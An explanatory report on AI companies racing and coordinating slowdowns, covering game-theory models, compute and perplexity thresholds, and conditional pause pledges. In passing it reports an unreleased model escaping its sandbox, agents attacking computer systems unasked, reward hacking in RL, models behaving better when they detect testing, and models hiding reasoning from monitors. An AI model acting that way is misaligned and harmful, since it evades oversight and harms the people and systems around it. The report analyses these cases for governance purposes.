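A big lead lets the leader be more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know everyone's capability, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the leader takes half the possible precautions if enmity is 1 and all of them if enmity is 0.5.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that the trailing side may be the one that takes the risk. In their model of two states, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a close race. But a very hostile laggard that is not far behind will sacrifice safety to win, and in that case catching up lowers the shared risk. They also find that making a technology safer can lead states to use riskier versions of it, which may cancel the benefit. Falling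 behind also led people to make unsafe choices in a laboratory race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

A leader might be able to persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers such a pact. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

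### What makes cooperation on safety more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that encourage companies to keep investing in safety when this slows them down. One is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The rest correspond to the four payoffs in the two-company game. Changing each payoff by 2 points when *d* is 20% has these effects on the 44% confidence a company needs:

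| Factor | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: cooperating together is worth more | Both go slowly: 5 to 7 | 36% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | Going slowly alone: −8 to −6 | 29% |
| Low advantage: exploiting a cooperator gains less | Racing alone: 0 to −2 | 36% |
| Shared downside: racing together is worse | Both race: −4 to −6 | 29% |

Liability for accidents creates both low advantage and shared downside by making it less profitable to neglect safety, whatever competitors do. Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expect the pressures to be weaker for AI because customers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a system is. A company also can't lose more in a catastrophe than it is able to pay.

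They point out that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since any change that solves the second would also solve the first. Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because a company that cheats risks retaliation later. Their analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that benefit outweighs the advantage of being first, there is less reason to race.

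### Would companies slow down if they trusted each other?

Some developers describe their own position as an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered "I think so." Leaders of rival companies called for a slowdown that September. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed.

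Journalists and analysts often call the same situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Martin (2026) also uses the term in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. A company that would slow down once it had this assurance is in an assurance game.

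There are also reasons to think companies would race regardless of what their rivals did. Martin notes that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. In the two-company game, doubling the prize to 20 raises the dividing line from 10% to 17%, so at a risk of 15%, a company that would have matched its rival's restraint would now race instead.

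*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company's failure to slow down on its own doesn't show whether it is bluffing or sincere, because in both games slowing down alone is the worst outcome and companies race when they expect their rivals to race. Outsiders could tell a bluffing company from a sincere one only by seeing what it did after a rival had verifiably slowed down.

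*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model on other grounds. It argues that supporters of racing, who assume that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does, overestimate the gains and overlook the chance that racing will provoke the opponent to race too.

### The case against slowing at all

Others think a slowdown would be a mistake even if everyone joined. Nvidia's chief executive told a conference in September 2026 to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic's chief executive supports slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he accepts that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave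 it to authoritarian powers. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Critics also fear that a slowdown would cede the lead to China.

If delay hurts the companies, each might get only 2 instead of 5 when both go slowly. At a risk below about 7%, both would then do better if they both raced than if they both went slowly, which game theorists call a deadlock. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma from 7% to 16% and an assurance game above that.

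The laboratory race has a similar threshold. Two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose the unsafe one could each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe together was therefore better only if the risk of disaster was above 13%.

The turning point can be much higher if developers lose only what they would have gained when a disaster happens. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes such a model, in which developers copy whatever has worked for others. If skipping precautions doubles their speed, they do better as a group by skipping them when the risk of disaster is below 50%. Between 50% and 83%, they would do better as a group by taking precautions but mostly end up skipping them. They settle on taking precautions only when the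 risk is above 83%.

A coordination mechanism can't help the companies in a deadlock. People outside the companies may still want the race slowed, because they share the risk of disaster without sharing the rewards of winning.

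## Compute thresholds and capability levels as shared limits for AI

AI developers that want to slow down together need to agree on where to stop, as do governments that want to require them to slow down. Most existing laws draw the line at an amount of computation used in training (a compute threshold), while companies' own safety policies draw it at what a model can do (a capability level). In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text.

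### Counting the operations

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. For every token, each parameter is used in about two arithmetic operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. Total training compute, in FLOP, is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

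In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave both figures for its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An outsider without those figures can estimate the total from the hardware. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and finish training in about 69 days. Buying and running that many chips leaves purchase records and electricity bills, so an inspector could check whether a declared total was plausible.

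The formula overestimates training computation if it counts every parameter of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter gives 6.0 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model over the European Union's threshold. The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers, and a full estimate must include that computation too.

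Regulators chose compute largely because developers know it in advance. A company has to budget for a training run before starting it, so a law can impose duties before the model exists, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. Large runs have also generally produced more capable models, and because they are expensive, a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

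### Two powers of ten

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notifying the European Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
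| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publishing information about new models and reporting critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a developer to stop training. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

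The 10^26 threshold has remained in use beyond the order that introduced it. California and New York both adopted it, as did South Korea in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. The number seems to have served as a focal point for legislators, though they also had a practical reason to copy one another, because companies prefer to deal with one definition. The EU kept its own threshold of 10^25, which some Americans now favour. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft federal safety bill circulating in Congress in October, which the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks attributed to Anthropic, used 10^25. Governments have therefore converged on two thresholds, a factor of ten apart. Both are powers of ten, as were nearly all the answers Schelling got when he asked people to name a sum of money.

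Developers show little sign of treating either number as a stopping point. In 2024, Meta's model was already at nearly four times the EU threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP and objects that a cutoff 100 times lower would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones.

Days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that McCandlish credited better algorithms. Staying under the legal threshold doesn't seem to have been a reason. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, says that the figure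 includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more, and he and Sacks could both be right.

### Staying under the line

A fixed compute threshold weakens over time mainly because algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in a little over two years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, but the legal thresholds apply to the training of one model at a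 time.

Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers and picks up much of its ability. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 4% of the EU threshold. The EU Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such training data, but this may be hard to trace if the answers came from another company's model.

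A model can also do more of its work after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around ever-larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer instead of 1,000, each answer takes about 50 times as much computation, while the training total stays the same.

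Finally, a company could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, giving up 1% of the computation to avoid the duties. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this on purpose, but it would be hard to detect because most companies keep their training totals secret.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these limitations but still recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They advise against using it to decide what safeguards a model needs. False alarms are acceptable in a first filter if the closer look takes little effort, but the filter must not miss many dangerous models. By McCandlish's figures, a filter at 10^26 now misses several of the most capable models. McCandlish said that reliance on that number had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside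 the rules. Since June, Anthropic has therefore recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

A compute threshold is much weaker as a ceiling, because it stays fixed while models trained with less compute than the threshold become more capable. This would also be a problem for any treaty that relied on monitoring large computing clusters.

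Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Unlike a limit on single training runs, this would restrict the experiments that produce better algorithms. But someone would have to classify every job a company runs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

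### Stopping at what a model can do

Holden Karnofsky set out the main alternative in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would require, and commits to delaying release or further training if a model reaches that ability before the safeguards are ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model from theft. The promise is easier to make early because the developer pays for the safeguards only if it builds such a model.

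At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to set its own. The result was a shared format with different lines in it, as the triggers for AI that does AI research show. They come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

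| Company | Top trigger for AI research | Who decides that a model has met it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress speeds up so much that two years' worth, at the 2018–2024 pace, takes one | Senior executives |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
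| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Internal review bodies |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's trigger but not OpenAI's speed test. If its threshold is met, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy once contained a similar promise, but a February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not.

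In all three cases, the company that would lose out by stopping also decides whether it has to stop. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wanted such policies to develop into "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Outside judges would still have to measure the ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had crossed it. Tests can also miss an ability that a different prompt or an extra tool would bring out, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

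### Pachocki's shared ceiling

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

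OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has taken the measure on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

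Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. An industry standard would specify the first limit and the milestone. Pachocki thought this was urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and progress might then outpace work on monitoring.

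A single loss figure reflects many abilities at once, and it doesn't max out as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, which gives them time to stop. A ceiling on pretraining would also limit one threat to monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but *An Alien Mind* warned that this was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down.

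Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the plan. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural basis for limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) collects these and other reactions and raises two problems. Perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining, and scores depend on choices such as how a model divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.25, both have a total loss of 25 and predict the passage equally well, but the second has the worse score.

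OpenAI's models illustrate the other problem. Their pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a ceiling just above GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, including its first reasoning models.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". As The Rupture Brief notes, the post names no outside verifier or government overseer. Rivals have to take OpenAI's word for the pause, so it does little to reassure them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms keep pacing because each would soon see the other speed up. Rivals also can't tell from a past pause at what point OpenAI would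 stop again. Pachocki raised that issue in an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, saying "We must establish a stopping point."

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. Each company tests on its own code and in its own units, so Anthropic's lower loss doesn't show that it is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

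Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, beginning with its blindness to RL. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

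Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a ceiling. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year with perplexity held constant, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If this applied to the leading companies, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75% of normal speed, and Ivanov says the result may not carry over, especially once a ceiling had made RL the main way to improve. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a large effect for a single rule. The results were also similar for code, web text and other writing, which partly addresses the criticism that OpenAI's use of code distorted its curve.

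The second drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, train partly towards another objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from the training data. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. To lower its score on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

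Kaplan's third objection is that a ceiling on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous. Companies would put more RL into smaller models, or slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. RL rewards high scores, so a flaw in one of the thousands of tasks Anthropic uses can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing what its developers wanted. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

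It must also be weighed against Pachocki's worry that stronger pretraining lets models hide more of their reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but replies that pretraining also improves the AI systems used as monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

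Some coverage overstated the disagreement. Faisal summarises Kaplan's answer as saying the brake wouldn't work, but Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning. Anthropic would add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Kaplan wants them to test unreleased models, because those are most likely to speed up research inside a company. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so a check at release would have come too late to catch it. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capability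 research.

### Which line could hold

A good focal limit is one that developers can identify without discussion, can see others keeping, and can't easily reinterpret. Compute thresholds do best on the first two criteria, because 10^26 operations means the same thing to everyone and chips are easier to inspect than capabilities. But the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and each revision reopens the argument about where it should be. If it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 in a year, a company can ask why it shouldn't be 3 × 10^25.

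Perplexity has no such reference point. A limit of 0.75 on OpenAI's scale could not be carried over to Anthropic's, where Claude 1 was already at 0.313. An outside evaluator could make the scores comparable by testing every model on the same unpublished text and scoring per character instead of per token. Ivanov's study did something similar for open models, using text from after their training. The evaluator would still need to watch for companies that deliberately worsened their models' scores.

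Even a common scale wouldn't show where the danger starts. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. That uncertainty matters because players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments mostly broke their pledges when they had little idea where the threshold for disaster lay. A limit on perplexity or compute would require companies to give up something valuable at a point that might be far too early or already too late.

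Limits on capability levels come closest to being based on the danger itself. Both Pachocki and Kaplan want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. "No AI research without people in control" is a qualitative limit, like the wartime rule against gas, and better algorithms can't make it obsolete. But violations would be much harder to observe than the use of gas, because a rival can't see how much of another company's research its models are doing, and "in control" is open to interpretation. For now, only people inside the company could tell whether it was following the rule.

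The measures are therefore more useful together than as alternatives. A low compute threshold could determine which companies must admit evaluators, those evaluators could use perplexity as an early sign that a much stronger model was coming, and an agreed capability level could determine when a company must stop. The companies would first have to replace their three different triggers with one, and give the evaluators the power to declare that a model had met it.

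## Conditional promises to slow or pause AI

Even if AI companies agreed on where to stop, each would want assurance that the others would stop there too. A company can get this by making its restraint depend on the others', as the two countries with the polluted lake did. AI companies have published several conditional statements about slowing down, and researchers and campaigners have proposed others. In most of the companies' statements, the company making the promise also decides whether its condition is met.

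### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow. The letter called for a verifiable pause by all the main developers, but it offered no way to turn one lab's agreement into agreement by all of them. A lab that complied would have stopped alone, which is the worst outcome in the two-company game.

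A lack of assurance that rivals would also pause may not fully explain why labs kept training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He likened studying the models of that time to learn about alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A lab whose leaders believed this would have kept training even if every rival had stopped.

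### Promises that depend on one rival

OpenAI made an early conditional promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise could end a race just as it became most dangerous, but OpenAI would judge whether the rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic when Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. This didn't necessarily break the promise, because the charter left OpenAI free to decide that Anthropic wasn't close enough or careful enough.

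Other clauses let a company relax its precautions if a rival takes fewer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's safety policy used to contain a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

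Such a clause might deter a rival that values the company's restraint, but it can also lead other companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose five companies each promise to keep strong safeguards unless another drops them. One defection then releases the other four from their promises, much as one country's repeal cancelled all the climate cuts in the example by Heitzig and colleagues. OpenAI limits this effect by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, although they could still be weak.

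### Pausing whenever a model fails a test

A pause could instead depend on what a model can do, whoever built it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Suppose company A has a new model that might be able to help design biological weapons. The scheme has five steps:

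1. A or an outside auditor tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and it fails.
2. A stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. A, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. A isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
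5. The companies resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | What makes companies comply | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Monitoring by the other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
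| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | Separate contracts with the auditor, who monitors them | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the weakest, because one developer that refuses to join might cause severe harm. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually require pauses by law. A contract alone may not be enough, since a company can break it and pay the penalty. A fixed penalty of $500 million would not stop a company that expected to earn $5 billion by continuing, so they suggest tying penalties to revenue.

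The scheme also gives companies new ways to cheat. A leader could fake a failed test to hold back its competitors, and if each company had its own auditor, a laggard might trigger a pause to catch up. Developers could train models to pass the tests without making them safe, or save up better algorithms for a sudden leap after the pause, as Anthropic feared they would under a perplexity ceiling. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, protection for whistleblowers and limits on research during a pause.

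The hardest terms to define are "dangerous" and "similar", and the paper leaves both open. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but companies would still have to agree on which capabilities were dangerous enough.

Something like the second step happened in 2026 without the third. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei wrote in September that every leading company should act as if the summer's most serious incident had happened to it. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. But Anthropic didn't announce a training delay until 30 November,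 and it said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

### What Anthropic said it would do

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". The company also wrote that a useful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

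Leading companies rarely say this about their most profitable products, but "we expect" makes it a prediction rather than a promise. Anthropic itself pointed out that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Its statement included none of these rules and didn't define which companies are near the frontier.

If a rival made the same statement, both companies could keep training without breaking their word, because each would be waiting for the other to verifiably stop. They have no neutral agency, like the one in the polluted-lake example, to pick the more ambitious outcome and enforce it.

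Checking whether companies had paused would also be difficult. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. A company that quietly continued while the others paused could take the lead. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change which company led.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dealt with the checking problem first. It gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

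| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Let embedded outside evaluators into each leading company | Nothing in Anthropic's case, since it committed to this alone |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries | The other companies, and government help with legal obstacles |
| Seek an agreement with authoritarian governments | Other states, and a way to verify compliance |

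Amodei named METR as one possible supplier of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The two-company game partly supports this. With no penalty, evaluators don't change a company's choice. At a 5% risk of disaster, a penalty of 3 is enough to deter a company from racing against a slow rival if evaluators always catch cheating, but the penalty must exceed 5 if they catch it only half the time.

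That game, however, has only one round. If companies can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a rival speeding up can be enough to deter a company from breaking its commitment. Evaluators could make this threat effective without government penalties if they were free to tell rivals quickly about a breach, rather than reporting only to the company that hosts them.

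Karpf argues more broadly that an industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, the company announced a delay in training its latest model, which it admitted would hurt it competitively. This is some evidence against the view that a listed company will never give anything up for safety, though its strength depends on how much Anthropic gave up.

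### The steps Anthropic took alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for others. The company had started working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

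Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends only on the company's opinion, so a rival can't predict when it would take effect.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate what such steps would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The table also includes the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require:

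| Waiting period, applied to every new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than itself because it applies again to each new model. By contrast, Lifland's group estimated that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else during those weeks. If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's most publicised step is its least important. But they are all very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

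Lifland thinks Amodei is wrong to suggest that companies can make the risks very small without an international agreement, because safety research needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland proposes that American companies pause their research as soon as possible to show that they are serious, and resume slowly if talks with China fail. This reverses the order in Anthropic's June statement, since the United States would pause first and only continuing the pause would depend on the talks.

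### Endorsements and an accord

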